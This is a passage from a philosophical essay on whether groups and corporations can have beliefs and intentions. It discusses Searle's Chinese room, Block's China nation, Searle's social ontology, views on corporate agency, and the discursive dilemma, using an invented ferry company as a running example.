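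Some of the objections are practical. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses the Churchlands' estimate that it would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> homunculi to represent the complexity of a mind. No one can picture a population of that size, so our intuitions about a billion people with radios may be unreliable. Block answers the objection that the system would be too slow by saying that he needs only the possibility of one that runs at normal speed, and he could give the same answer about numbers. But that answer would make the case even harder to imagine, and his argument relies on our finding the case absurd when we imagine it.

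Block's nation has less to do with aboutness than Searle's room. Something could have beliefs about the weather without feeling anything, so one can doubt that the nation has feelings without doubting that it has beliefs. Block also limits functionalism to the aspects of mental states that depend only on what is inside the thinker. He notes that believing that water is wet may require the right causal connection to water, which an exact functional duplicate could lack. A nation that functioned as a brain for an hour would have much the same problem as Swampman, because it would have no past in which its states could have come to be about anything in particular. Even a functionalist could therefore deny that the nation thinks about water.

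### From the stadium to the ship's bridge

The idea of using people as computer parts is older than either case. *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a story by a Soviet physicist, describes a congress of 1,400 young mathematicians who agree to spend a Sunday in a stadium playing a "purely mathematical game". Each player receives binary numbers from a neighbour, performs a simple operation on them and passes on the result. The narrator's job is to cut off all but the first four digits. After about four hours the players are tired and bored, and none of them knows what the game was for.

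The next day Professor Zarubin tells the participants that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, although none of them knows Portuguese. They had acted as a computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation was its memory, the Ukrainians held its grammar rules and the Russians held its dictionary. The translation is perfect except for the last word, which is garbled because a student had left early. Zarubin takes this to prove that machines can't think. A student called Golovin objects that single neurons don't have thoughts either, and that many neurons produce a thought together. The professor asks in reply whether "machine superthoughts" had been floating in the air above the stadium.

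Golovin gave up too easily. The players did produce the translation, and it would be wrong to deny this because no single player produced it. But the story does show how much depended on Zarubin. He wrote the program, knew what the numbers stood for and was the only one who could notice that "ekkedt" is not a word. In this respect the stadium resembles the vending machine, whose owner has to discover its mistakes.

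In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle replaces the room with a gym full of men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of a neural network, the same type of system as today's language models. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, and he argues that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of the men have, just as brains have features that neurons lack. Searle accepts that this is possible but says it has nothing to do with computation, because one man working alone could do the same computations in sequence. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that Searle's reasoning about such cases is fallacious.

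Searle's concession matters for organisations. The claim that a firm has beliefs rests on how its staff and their records interact with the world, for example when a shop counts its stock, orders more and complains about a late delivery. Hardly anyone makes the claim merely because the staff carry out a program. Searle's argument about programs does not rule out such beliefs, even if it is sound.

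A firm also differs from the room in what its people know. The man in the room understands nothing of the task, and the stadium players understand almost nothing. In a firm, the buyer knows about suppliers, the driver knows the roads, and the accountant knows whether there is enough money to pay the other two. Perhaps no one knows everything the firm's actions depend on, but most of its people know what their own part is for.

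Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation on a US Navy ship, treats the room as a small social system of this general type. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he takes it to show that a person and the system the person works in can have different cognitive properties. Searle, the rule book and the baskets of symbols together produce Chinese conversation, although Searle doesn't know any Chinese. Hutchins thinks cognitive scientists make the opposite mistake when they see what people achieve with tools and colleagues and assume that the whole process must happen in someone's head.

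Hutchins's own example, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, is the team that fixes a ship's position near land. The navigators measure the direction from the ship to at least three landmarks. Each measurement gives a line on the chart on which the ship must lie, and two lines are enough to fix its position. With three, small errors usually make the lines form a triangle instead of meeting at a point. A small triangle means that the information is good, but a large one means that something went wrong between observing the landmarks and drawing the lines, and the navigators become anxious and look for the fault.

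The navigation team can therefore detect some of its own mistakes, which the stadium couldn't. Its performance also depends on how the work is divided, as well as on how good each sailor is. But this doesn't show that the team has a belief about where the ship is. The person who draws the lines knows what they mean and uses them to form a belief about the ship's position. An opponent can say that the belief is the navigator's, that the marks on the chart have derived content, and that "the team knows where the ship is" is a convenient way of describing both. Searle can also accept that the room does things the man can't do while denying that understanding is one of them.

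### Does it help if the parts understand?

It seems natural to think that it does. The complaint about the room was that nobody in it knows what the symbols mean, and that complaint doesn't apply to the ship. The sailors' understanding also connects the team's records to the world. A sailor who knows what a lighthouse looks like won't take a bearing on a passing ferry, and one who knows what the bearings are for will question a figure that puts the ship on land.

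Members who understand their work make an organisation more likely to act sensibly, but they also make it easier to trace the organisation's content to them. If a clerk writes "delivery late" and a manager reads it and phones the supplier, the note seems to mean what it does because both of them know English. The man in the Chinese room can't supply the meaning of the symbols, so any content the system has comes from elsewhere, either from the people outside or from the system's own workings. An organisation whose members don't understand its messages is therefore a better test of whether a whole can have original content.

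Hilary Putnam tried to exclude such cases by definition. He proposed that a creature capable of feeling pain can't consist of parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for pain, so a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. Block argues that no such ban can be right. He imagines people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships in formation to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. A traveller settles among them and eats food grown from this imitation matter, and after some years her body consists mostly of it. Her neurons work just as before. It would be strange to conclude that she could no longer think because her body's matter was now made up of spaceships with people inside.

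Block concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The pilots know a lot of physics, but their knowledge only keeps the particles behaving like particles, and what the traveller believes does not depend on what the pilots think about it. In most organisations, by contrast, the meaning of a note in the files usually depends on what the staff take it to mean.

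But the staff's understanding may contribute to some of a firm's states without determining their content. Suppose an insurer's assessors report damage to individual houses, a clerk adds up the claims by district, and the pricing department applies a standard formula to the totals. Premiums rise in one valley because floods have become more common there, although nobody at the firm has realized this. Each assessor has seen only a few flooded houses, and the clerk only the figures. The assessors' shared vocabulary determines what "flood" means on a claim form, but it is less clear that anyone's understanding makes the higher premium a response to increased risk in the valley. An opponent will attribute that content to whoever designed the formula, as with Zarubin and the stadium. The case that the content is the insurer's own would be stronger if the firm also noticed when its premiums were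 wrong and changed the formula.

### Why Searle requires consciousness

Searle denies that groups have minds because they are not conscious. This argument adds to the Chinese room and is separate from his theory that institutions exist through acceptance. According to his connection principle, which he defends in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, a state is intentional only if it is conscious or could become so. On this view, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, because she could consciously think so when she woke up.

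The argument for the principle begins with the fact that we think of things under some aspects and not others, as in the example of Jones and the Mad Strangler. Similarly, a person who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O. Searle calls this feature of a state its aspectual shape.

Searle argues that facts available to an outside observer never completely settle a state's aspectual shape. Someone who wants water and someone who wants H<sub>2</sub>O may reach for the same glass, and describing their neurons wouldn't specify the aspect under which each wants it. But while a belief is unconscious, he thinks, nothing is going on except activity in neurons. So an unconscious belief can have an aspectual shape only because the brain can produce a conscious thought with that shape. A state that could never become conscious would have no aspectual shape and so wouldn't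 be intentional. Searle also holds that all consciousness is in individual brains, so on his view no state of a group could be intentional.

However, organisations also appear to treat things under different aspects. A bank may have the same woman on its books under both her maiden name and her married name, and refuse her a loan under one while offering her twice as much under the other. The bank's dealings with her depend on how its records identify her, just as a person's dealings with Jones depend on whether she identifies him as the Mad Strangler. Searle can reply that the two names identify the woman in different ways only because people read them, so the aspects are derived too. That may be right for the names, but the reply needs an argument about where the bank's content comes from, and the connection principle was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

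It is also unclear whether consciousness can settle what a thought is about, as Searle needs it to. Dennett's tribe had conscious thoughts about the gas they called "glug", but these didn't settle whether they were thinking of methane or of gaseous hydrocarbons in general. If consciousness leaves some aspects of content open, an organisation's lack of consciousness can't be the only reason why its content is unsettled. Searle could reply that consciousness settles enough to make a thought definite. He would then have to explain why nothing else, such as a long history of correction and use, could settle as much.

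Overgaard and Salice also mention a different argument, from Uriah Kriegel, that genuine intentionality always involves representing something *for* someone, and that this requires consciousness. A sentence in a book represents something for the reader but nothing for the book. This captures part of what seems to be missing in the Chinese room. Defenders of group minds will ask why a chart can't represent the coast for a navigation team that uses it to steer, even if the team has no experiences of its own.

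Searle's claim that intentionality requires consciousness counts against group intentionality only if groups are not conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel challenges the assumption that they are not in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists think that consciousness depends on how physical things are organised, and most of them would accept that aliens very different from us could be conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent aliens whose thinking takes place across detachable limbs that signal to one another, and others whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If such creatures behaved as intelligently as we do, he argues, it would be prejudice to deny that they were conscious because their parts were separate or had nervous systems of their own. The United States is also a physical thing with separate parts. Its citizens exchange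 enormous amounts of information, and it monitors itself, pursues goals and responds to threats.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional on materialism, and some readers will take it as a reason to doubt that view. A materialist can also reply that it matters how information moves, not only how much there is. Block's nation copies the organisation of a human mind exactly, but the actual United States doesn't. Even a conscious country might not satisfy the connection principle. Under that principle, the United States could believe that its budget is in deficit only if the country itself could think so consciously. Some dim experience of another kind, while its accountants did the thinking, would not be enough.

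### Belief without experience

Many philosophers who think that groups have beliefs do not think that groups are conscious. Philip Pettit, Deborah Tollefsen, Christian List and Margaret Gilbert all defend group belief while denying or doing without group experience. Overgaard and Salice argue that this combination is unstable. Unlike Searle, they don't claim that all intentionality requires consciousness. Their argument concerns belief in particular:

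1. To believe something, one has to take it to be true, or "endorse" it.
2. To endorse something, one has to be disposed to judge consciously that it is true.
3. Groups that are not conscious have no such disposition.
4. So groups that are not conscious have no beliefs.

They regard the first premise as almost trivial, so they focus on the second. They try to explain endorsement without mentioning consciousness and reject each attempt. Representing a claim as true is not enough, because someone who assumes it in order to refute it also does that. Being ready to draw conclusions from the claim is not enough either, since she will draw them while refuting it. Behaviour doesn't seem to be enough either. They borrow William Alston's example of a military commander who must act without reliable information about the enemy. He assumes that the enemy holds a nearby hill and gives whatever orders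 make sense if it does. He may behave exactly like someone who believes this, but he has no settled view.

Overgaard and Salice also argue, more directly, that it is close to incoherent to say someone believes a claim if it would never seem true to her, even when she is awake, alert and thinking clearly about whether it is true, with her memory in good order. They compare her to someone who is said to like the taste of chilli because of activity in her brain, although she never finds it pleasant. A speaker's hidden information about grammar fails the same test. If a linguist states a rule, an ordinary speaker may have no idea whether it is correct, so the rule is not among her beliefs, even though it helps to explain how she talks.

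The commander example supports Overgaard and Salice less than it first appears to. He and a true believer may give the same orders that afternoon, but they would probably act differently over a longer period. The commander would welcome a scout's report, keep some troops in reserve and drop the assumption after the battle. A believer would also rely on the belief for other purposes and might be surprised to learn that it was false. Similarly, a company may assume 3% inflation for one budget, or it may rely on that figure in its wage offers, prices and loans and revise them all when the figure proves wrong. If these wider patterns explain the difference between assuming and believing, the second premise loses much of its support. Overgaard and Salice would answer that someone could in principle keep up an assumption in all these ways without believing it, but then it is not obvious what she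 lacks that a believer has.

Gilbert argues instead that group belief need not meet every condition that applies to individual belief, and that it is a mistake to judge groups by standards designed for single human beings. Overgaard and Salice object that if a state can count as a group's belief without being available to conscious judgement, then a speaker's unconscious grammatical information should count as her belief too, since it can guide what she does in similar ways. Defenders of group minds often argue that groups deserve the same treatment as individuals when they meet the same conditions, so they can't apply a lower standard to groups without explaining why the difference matters.

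It doesn't help to point out that the members of a group can make conscious judgements. In some cases that Gilbert and Pettit describe, no member believes what the group believes. Even when some members do, Overgaard and Salice insist that the owner of a belief must be the one able to judge it true. If little men in someone's head consciously knew the rules of grammar, that person would not thereby believe the rules.

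The most important reply relies on Block's distinction between two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and controlling action. A company's management can have the sales figures available in this way whether or not the company feels anything. List holds that group agents can certainly have access consciousness, and Tollefsen suggests that intentional agency requires it. If endorsement needs only access consciousness, the second premise is true but doesn't undermine their views, because the groups they have in mind can meet its requirement.

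Overgaard and Salice's first of two answers is that something with no experiences may be unable to have access consciousness, because the two types of consciousness might be the same thing or access might depend on experience. Block thinks that some individual states are access conscious without being phenomenally conscious, but he denies that a creature with no phenomenal consciousness could have access consciousness. This is partly a dispute about what to call "consciousness", though. A defender of group belief can give up the word and still say that the content is available for reasoning and action, which is what she needed.

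Overgaard and Salice's other answer is that information can be available for use without being used. They imagine a man called Jack who believes that penguins live at the South Pole. While he looks for beer in the fridge, this information may be ready for use, but he isn't thinking about penguins. Adding a further state that represents his belief and is also ready for use wouldn't make him think about them, and neither would adding more states of the same type. They infer that these states lack the experience he has when he consciously thinks of penguins.

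That inference goes further than the example. Jack fails to use the information at the fridge, but a group can use information as well as have it ready. When a board discusses falling sales and closes two shops because of them, it uses the sales figures in its decision. Overgaard and Salice will say that this use is *conscious* only if someone experiences it, and that the directors' experiences belong to the directors rather than to the board. But the argument was supposed to settle whether belief needs conscious use or only the right kind of use. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every other explanation and put the burden on their opponents to find one.

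If Overgaard and Salice are right, groups could still have desires or intentions, or states that resemble beliefs and guide action much as beliefs do. They think group minds without beliefs would be less interesting to philosophers of mind, although they allow that people who want to explain how groups coordinate might not care. The lack of beliefs would matter more for agency if, as many philosophers think, nothing can act intentionally without them. Someone who wants a beer won't do anything in particular about it unless she has some idea where to find one. But a state that isn't strictly a belief might still direct her to the fridge, and a company might find its suppliers in the same way.

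## A company created by declaration

Searle, who denies that groups have minds, also has the best-known theory of how companies come to exist. He developed it in the article *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) and the books *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010). On this theory, a company is real but exists only because people accept that it does. This seems to support the objection, since it is hard to see how something whose existence depends on what people think could have thoughts of its own.

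Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Mary, found a limited company, Island Ferries, to run a ferry to a nearby island. "Limited" means that if the company fails, its owners lose what they put into it but don't have to pay the rest of its debts.

### Two sisters with one plan

The sisters act together in founding the company, and Searle's theory begins with what "together" means. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, starts from Searle's example of two scenes in a park. In one, it begins to rain and the people sitting on the grass run to a shelter in the middle. In the other, they make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. The difference has to be in their intentions. Someone running from the rain intends to reach the shelter whatever the others do, while a dancer intends her run as her part in the ballet they are performing together.

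Searle calls the dancer's intention a we-intention. He thinks that no set of ordinary "I intend" states adds up to one, even if everyone also knows what everyone else intends. He imagines business school graduates who have all learned that they will help humanity most by pursuing their selfish interests. Each intends to help humanity in this way and knows that the others do too, but they aren't cooperating. They would be cooperating if they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity by being selfish, even if they then behaved in the same way.

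A we-intention is nevertheless a state of one person. Searle requires any account of it to be consistent with the fact that society consists only of individuals, with no group mind. He also requires that a person could have the same intention even if she were completely wrong about what was going on. If Mary has lost interest and signs the papers only to humour her sister, Ruth still has a we-intention, because she is signing as her part in what she believes is their founding of a company together.

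Ludwig accepts both requirements but thinks we-intentions are ordinary intentions with an unusual content. His analysis begins with the sentence "We sang the national anthem", which can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps on different days, or that we sang it together. On the first reading, each of us brought about an event of singing. On the second, all of us, and nobody else, brought about a single event. The second reading requires only several agents and one event, although the grammar can suggest one big agent that did the singing, because "we" stands where "I" stands in "I sang the national anthem".

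Zaibert (2003) argues in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* that Searle's we-intentions conflict with his own earlier work on intention. A person can want fine weather but can't intend it, because she can intend only what she thinks she can bring about. Ruth doesn't control whether Mary signs, so it is unclear how Ruth can intend that the two of them found a company. In his 2010 book, Searle says that each person intends only her own contribution and believes that the others will make theirs. That seems sensible, but it makes we-intentions look more like a combination of intentions and beliefs, which he had said they weren't. On either version, all the intentions involved in founding Island Ferries belong to the sisters and the officials who deal with them.

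### From a signed form to a company

People can make a log into a bench because its size and shape allow them to sit on it. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* (Miller 2005) explains that, on Searle's view, money is different. The owner of a five-dollar bill can obtain five dollars' worth of goods only because people in general treat the bill as having that power, not because of anything about the paper. Searle calls this type of role a status function. A review of his 2010 book in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a hundred-dollar bill, which as paper is worth no more than a one-dollar bill.

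In 1995 Searle held that people create status functions through rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, pieces of paper from a certain government press (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). He calls such rules constitutive because they make possible the thing they are about. Chess is impossible without its rules, whereas people could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use. One rule can build on another. Certain ink marks count as Ruth's signature, her signature on the right form counts as an application, and the registrar's approval of the application counts as founding the company. Searle thought any such series must start with a plain physical fact, such as ink on paper.

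In the 2010 book, Searle puts more weight on declarations, which are speech acts that make something true by representing it as true, as when a chairwoman closes a meeting by saying that it is closed. He argues that people create and maintain all institutional facts with representations that work this way, even if nobody uses the word "declare". For example, a bank that sends Island Ferries a statement helps maintain it as a company.

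In this way people mainly create rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. Island Ferries can own a boat, borrow money and sue its suppliers. These powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. If the company owes a boatyard £80,000, its treasurer has a reason to pay even if nobody at the company wants to.

Miller doubts that acceptance can produce rights and duties in general. Some animals use tools, and so give things functions in Searle's sense, without creating any duties. And if human rights existed only where people accepted them, a society that accepted none could not violate its victims' rights. This is a serious problem for a general theory of rights but not for an account of companies, since it is plausible that Island Ferries can sue only because a legal system allows it to.

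Acceptance in Searle's sense doesn't require approval, or even attention. A rival who hates Island Ferries recognises it by taking it to court. Searle mentions a dollar bill that falls through a crack in the floor at the printing works, so that nobody ever uses it or thinks of it as money. It is still money, because it meets the conditions of a general rule that people accept. Similarly, a registered company that everyone has forgotten remains a company, because people still accept company law. This dependence on acceptance is constitutive, so if people permanently stopped recognising companies, Island Ferries would cease to exist even if nothing else changed.

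### What is the company made of?

A dollar bill is a piece of paper and a president is a human being, but it is hard to find a physical thing that counts as Island Ferries. The company would still exist if it sold its boat and its office, if the sisters sold their shares, or if the certificate of incorporation burned and had to be replaced. So a company seems to have nothing to fill the place of X in "X counts as Y".

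Barry Smith pressed this objection in *The Construction of Social Reality*, a published exchange with Searle that shares its title with the 1995 book. His example is money in a bank account. Searle had insisted that money must have some physical realisation, even if only "a blip on a computer disk". Smith replies that the blip is a record of the money. He seems to be right, since a bank that backs up its records does not double its customers' savings. Likewise, the company's entry in the register is a record of the company.

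Searle later gave up the requirement that a status function be given to an existing object. He now allows that people can create one simply by declaring that there is an entity with certain powers. He quotes the Californian law under which a corporation begins to exist when its founders file the articles of incorporation. Nothing that existed before the filing turns into the corporation. The physical things involved are the people who acquire rights and duties through it, such as its owners, directors and creditors.

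This leaves open what Searle thinks a company is. The economist Tony Lawson believes in social objects, and he contrasts this with Searle's reluctance to admit anything more than institutional facts about non-social objects, such as the fact that a piece of paper counts as money. With a company, there is no such object for the facts to be about. Searle could say that facts about Island Ferries are complicated facts about people's rights against one another, in which case there may be nothing there to have an attitude. Or he could accept that the company is an object in its own right. The law treats it as a single debtor, so when the ferry damages the pier, the harbour authority can normally claim the company's money but not the sisters' houses. But a thing can owe money without having a mind, as when a dead woman's estate owes taxes.

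### What acceptance leaves open

Even if a company's existence depends on acceptance, it doesn't follow that its beliefs and aims do too. People can be wrong about many features of things that exist by acceptance. Searle (2010) points out that there can be a recession without anyone recognising it. Similarly, Island Ferries could be insolvent while its directors, its bank and its auditors all believed it was sound. Debts depend on acceptance, but once the company has debts and assets, nobody's opinion determines which are greater.

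Miller makes a similar point with a story about artefacts. Robinson Crusoe invents a tool for opening coconuts but has become so pessimistic that he thinks it won't work. Friday opens coconuts with it, but a drug Crusoe has given him makes him believe that he never succeeds. Nobody believes the tool is a working coconut opener, but it is one. Whether it is one depends on Crusoe's intention in making it and Friday's in using it, but not on anyone believing that it is.

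A company's attitudes might be like its solvency, which acceptance alone does not settle. People's acceptance would settle that Island Ferries exists and who may act for it, but what it believed would depend on how it used information. To show that a company's attitudes have only derived content, a defender of the objection needs the further premise that a company believes or wants only what people accept that it believes or wants.

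That premise is true of some corporate attitudes. If the board resolves that Island Ferries regrets last week's cancellations, the company's regret consists in the resolution. The directors created it by declaration, much as the sisters created the company. But suppose the annual report states that safety is the company's first priority, and everyone who works there sincerely agrees, yet the company's rosters, bonuses and repair budgets favour punctuality whenever the two conflict. If a company's aims were whatever people accepted them to be, nobody could discover that safety wasn't its first priority. An accident investigator apparently could. A defender of the premise can reply that the investigator has only learned something about rosters and budgets, and that it is loose talk to call the pattern an aim. That may be so, but the company's dependence on acceptance would not be the reason.

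### Whose intention is it?

Peter French gave the classic argument for corporate intentions in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He holds that every company has an internal decision structure. A chart of positions determines who decides what, and a set of rules, which refer to the company's basic policies, determines which decisions count as the company's. If a decision goes through the right positions and fits the policies, the company has acted for its own reasons. French discusses Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who vote for it may have private reasons, and one may even have taken a bribe, but the company joins because joining serves its policy of making profits. The same event is intentional under two descriptions, as the executives' voting and as Gulf's joining the cartel.

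French considers these intentions literal and the company's own, but doesn't discuss whether their content is derived. His decision structure resembles Searle's rule because it determines when some people's votes count as the company's decision. This does more to explain whose decision it is than where its content comes from. A defender of the objection can accept the whole structure and still say that the policies mean something only because people wrote and read them.

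The competing views are easiest to compare when the people who made a decision have died. Suppose that in 1998 the board of Island Ferries decides always to charge a tenth less than any rival, so that nobody else will find the route worth running. The minutes record the rule but not the reason. By 2025 all the directors are dead. Every spring, a clerk looks up the rivals' fares and sets the company's fare by the rule in the pricing manual. The current manager thinks the fare is low as a favour to the islanders. That summer, the only rival stops running the route. Did Island Ferries intend to drive it out?

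French can easily explain why the fare cut was the company's intentional act, since it followed from a policy still in force. Explaining the cut's purpose is harder, because nothing in that policy makes it a policy of excluding rivals rather than helping islanders.

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, would say that Island Ferries intended nothing. He argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that anyone who ascribes intentions to a company ascribes only as-if intentionality. So he denies that corporate attitudes have any content, even derived content. In earlier work he tied moral responsibility to agents whose own intentions move their own bodies, and a company has no body.

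Velasquez distinguishes two uses of as-if ascriptions. Some are descriptive, as when someone says that Island Ferries behaved as if it wanted the route to itself. Others are prescriptive and concern how to treat the company. A competition court might hold that Island Ferries intended to exclude its rival because firms that act this way ought to be penalized. Zaibert makes this second use more plausible by noting that, in criminal law, calling an act intentional is often a way of assigning blame. He cites Jeremy Bentham on the death of William II of England. Suppose that Sir Walter Tyrrel shot at a stag, knowing that he was as likely to hit the king. Bentham calls the killing "obliquely" intentional, although Tyrrel didn't want to kill the king. So a court's finding that a company intended something is weak evidence that the company has intentions.

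Still, Tyrrel wanted to hit the stag and knew the risk to the king, and Bentham's verdict relies on both facts. In the ferry case, the directors who wanted to exclude rivals died before 2025, and the clerk who cut the fare had no such aim. Velasquez can accept this. If a poacher dies after setting a trap that later catches a deer, the poacher's intention explains the result and the trap intends nothing. Island Ferries is much like the trap as long as it applies its rule mechanically.

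But "always" is too strong in his claim about as-if intentionality if the claim covers the company's documents, because the sentence in the pricing manual has derived content. At most, the company's supposed attitudes are like the lawn's thirst.

Ludwig takes ordinary statements about companies literally. *Proxy Agency* (2017) discusses cases where what one person or group does counts as something another has done. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy, and when the US Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. His article *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) applies this approach to the impression that a corporation's agency is independent of the successive groups of people who fill its positions. He explains those positions as status roles, which are status functions that a person carries out partly by acting intentionally.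 Unlike a banknote, which serves as money without doing anything, a treasurer has to act to carry out the role.

On this account, it can be literally true that Island Ferries cut its fare, because a clerk with the authority to cut it did so, but the intention was the clerk's. Ludwig therefore rejects corporate minds without saying that the company only behaved as if it had cut the fare. Like Searle, he accepts a form of the connection principle. He thinks a conscious mind could conceivably arise from a group of people, but sees no reason to think this ever happens.

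Ludwig's account explains how the fare cuts continued after 1998, since each new clerk took over the same role. It doesn't imply that the company had a purpose in 2025, because nobody in any role had the old purpose. Ludwig can say that there was no purpose by then, only a rule that other people had once adopted for a reason. Gab, who also prefers role-based accounts of institutional action, thinks they say too little about how people relate to their roles. For example, it isn't obvious whether the clerk acts for the reason behind the rule when she follows it without knowing that reason.

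### Attitudes that members give to a company

Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, come closest to saying outright that corporate attitudes have derived content. They hold that a group isn't literally an agent and has no "intrinsic" mental states, but can have "extrinsic" ones, which people, mainly its members, construct and attribute to it. Members propose what the group should aim at or believe, collectively accept some of the proposals, often as compromises, and then act on them. Tuomela and Mäkelä call a group's basic goals, values and norms its ethos. In a typical company the shareholders determine the ethos, and employees work within it, sometimes just for the money.

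Tuomela and Mäkelä compare corporate attitudes to those of a character in a play. The comparison is slightly unfortunate, because an actor who plays Hamlet doesn't intend to kill anyone, and nobody is killed. Attitudes like that would be as-if attitudes, whereas corporate attitudes have real effects, such as the clerk cutting the fare. Tuomela and Mäkelä explain these effects by saying that members adopt the group's ethos and let it guide what they do, so that the group can cause things through them. This fits derived content better than pretence.

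They also allow that the people who accept a group's ethos may not be the people who later act on it. So Island Ferries could keep the aim of excluding rivals after 1998, as long as its current owners or staff remained committed to it. But nobody in 2025 knows about that aim, so it is hard to see who attributes it to the company. Their account applies to the rule in the manual, which people still accept, but apparently not to the forgotten purpose.

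The test of constitutive dependence is also hard to apply to an attitude that members attribute to their own group. The two-bitser's owners were separate from the machine, so their interpretation could change while the machine stayed the same. The members of Island Ferries, however, are part of the company. If they all came to see the low fare as a service to the islanders, the company itself would have changed, and perhaps it would have changed its mind. The result is clearer when only outsiders change their interpretation, because journalists can't give the company a new aim by misunderstanding it. Tuomela and Mäkelä likewise allow that outsiders may attribute an act to a group when its members were acting against its ethos, so that strictly the act wasn't the group's.

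Where a corporate attitude just consists in the members' opinions about the company's aims, it is reasonable to call its content borrowed, because those opinions already have content before the company has any. One might object that the members are parts of the company, so it depends on them as a person depends on her brain, and not on other minds. But neurons, unlike members, have no opinions about what the person thinks.

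### An aim nobody has to attribute

The best reply to the objection is to look for corporate attitudes that don't consist in anyone's opinions about them. Suppose Island Ferries does more than follow a fixed rule. Its fares office has a target for the company's share of traffic on the route, and deepens the discount whenever the share falls. One year a rival survives the discount, and the property office, which has the same target, buys the only other mooring on the island. When the rival leaves, both offices stop. The staff think of this as keeping the numbers up. An observer who assumed that the company was trying to keep rivals off the route could predict that it would discount its fares when the next one arrived, and try something else if the discount failed. The manager's belief that the fare is a kindness to the islanders would make no difference to that prediction.

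This company is less like the poacher's trap, which can't try something else when the deer avoids it. Velasquez could still correctly trace each step to the individuals who caused it, but he would find it harder to say which of them had the aim that connects the discount with the mooring. Perhaps whoever set the target had it, or perhaps that person only wanted a bonus. The example doesn't prove that the company's aim has original content, since someone could treat the aim as a useful summary of what several offices do. But a defender of Ludwig's account would have to explain how the discount and the mooring are connected without mentioning any aim of the company's.

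Searle and Ludwig would add that an unconscious company can't have aims, however well it acts as if it had them. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that firms can be moral agents without phenomenal consciousness, even by a demanding Kantian standard. She considers three increasingly strict versions of that standard. The first requires an agent to act on principles that it could will everyone to follow, and to treat humanity as an end in itself. The second also requires it to give itself those principles and act out of respect for the moral law. The third adds the kind of sensitivity that people get from empathy. Hess argues that a firm can meet even this requirement, to the extent that it is necessary, by using information and insights that come from empathy. For example, if a captain noticed and reported that passengers were terrified in rough seas, and Island Ferries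 then cancelled more sailings, the company would have responded to their fear without feeling anything.

Hess's argument is directed at the claim that agency requires consciousness, and it is less effective against the claim that corporate content is borrowed. A defender of the objection will say that the insight about the passengers was the captain's. People also rely on one another for information, and a blind woman who learns from a friend that the ferry is red has a belief of her own. But she already had beliefs when her friend told her, and whether the company has any is in dispute. Hess's argument is more useful against the second step of the objection, that borrowed content is never a thing's own. A firm that adopted principles, applied them to new cases and changed its conduct in response to its captains' reports would be treating those principles much as the student treated the word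 "inflation".

Island Ferries as first described wouldn't meet Hess's second standard, because nobody at the firm knew the purpose of its discount and so the firm couldn't reconsider it. If the board held a review and rediscovered the purpose, the company could endorse the policy or drop it. But then the directors would know about the aim, and Ludwig could attribute it to them in their roles. Defenders of corporate attitudes face this problem generally, since a company is better able to examine its aims when its members know about them, but that knowledge also makes it easier to say that the aims belong to the members rather than the company. To avoid the problem, defenders need an attitude that the members know the group has, and act on, although none of them shares it.

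## A court whose verdict no judge accepts

Three judges can convict a man of murder even though each of them thinks he is not guilty of it. O'Madagain, in *Can Groups have Concepts?*, gives an example in which first-degree murder has three elements. The defendant must have caused a death, done so intentionally and acted with malice aforethought. The judges vote as follows:

| | Cause | Intent | Malice | Guilty |
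|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge accepts two of the elements and, since the law requires all three, validly concludes that the defendant is not guilty. If the court votes on guilt, it acquits him three to nil. But if it votes on each element and has bound itself to accept whatever follows from the results, it convicts him, because each element passes two to one.

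A court of the second type has the sort of attitude that Island Ferries lacked. The judges know that the court holds the defendant guilty, and they sign the judgment and pass sentence even though none of them agrees with the verdict.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, trace the problem to legal scholars, chiefly Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who called it the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. A majority of the judges accepts each point, but only one judge accepts both. List and Pettit show that the problem also arises outside courts. They imagine workers who own their firm deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work and most think they could bear the loss, but each worker rejects one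 of the three claims and so opposes the sacrifice. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' majority view on every question risks contradicting itself, so to keep its views consistent it must sometimes overrule the majority.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one rule that runs into this problem. List and Pettit proved that every rule of a certain broad type does.

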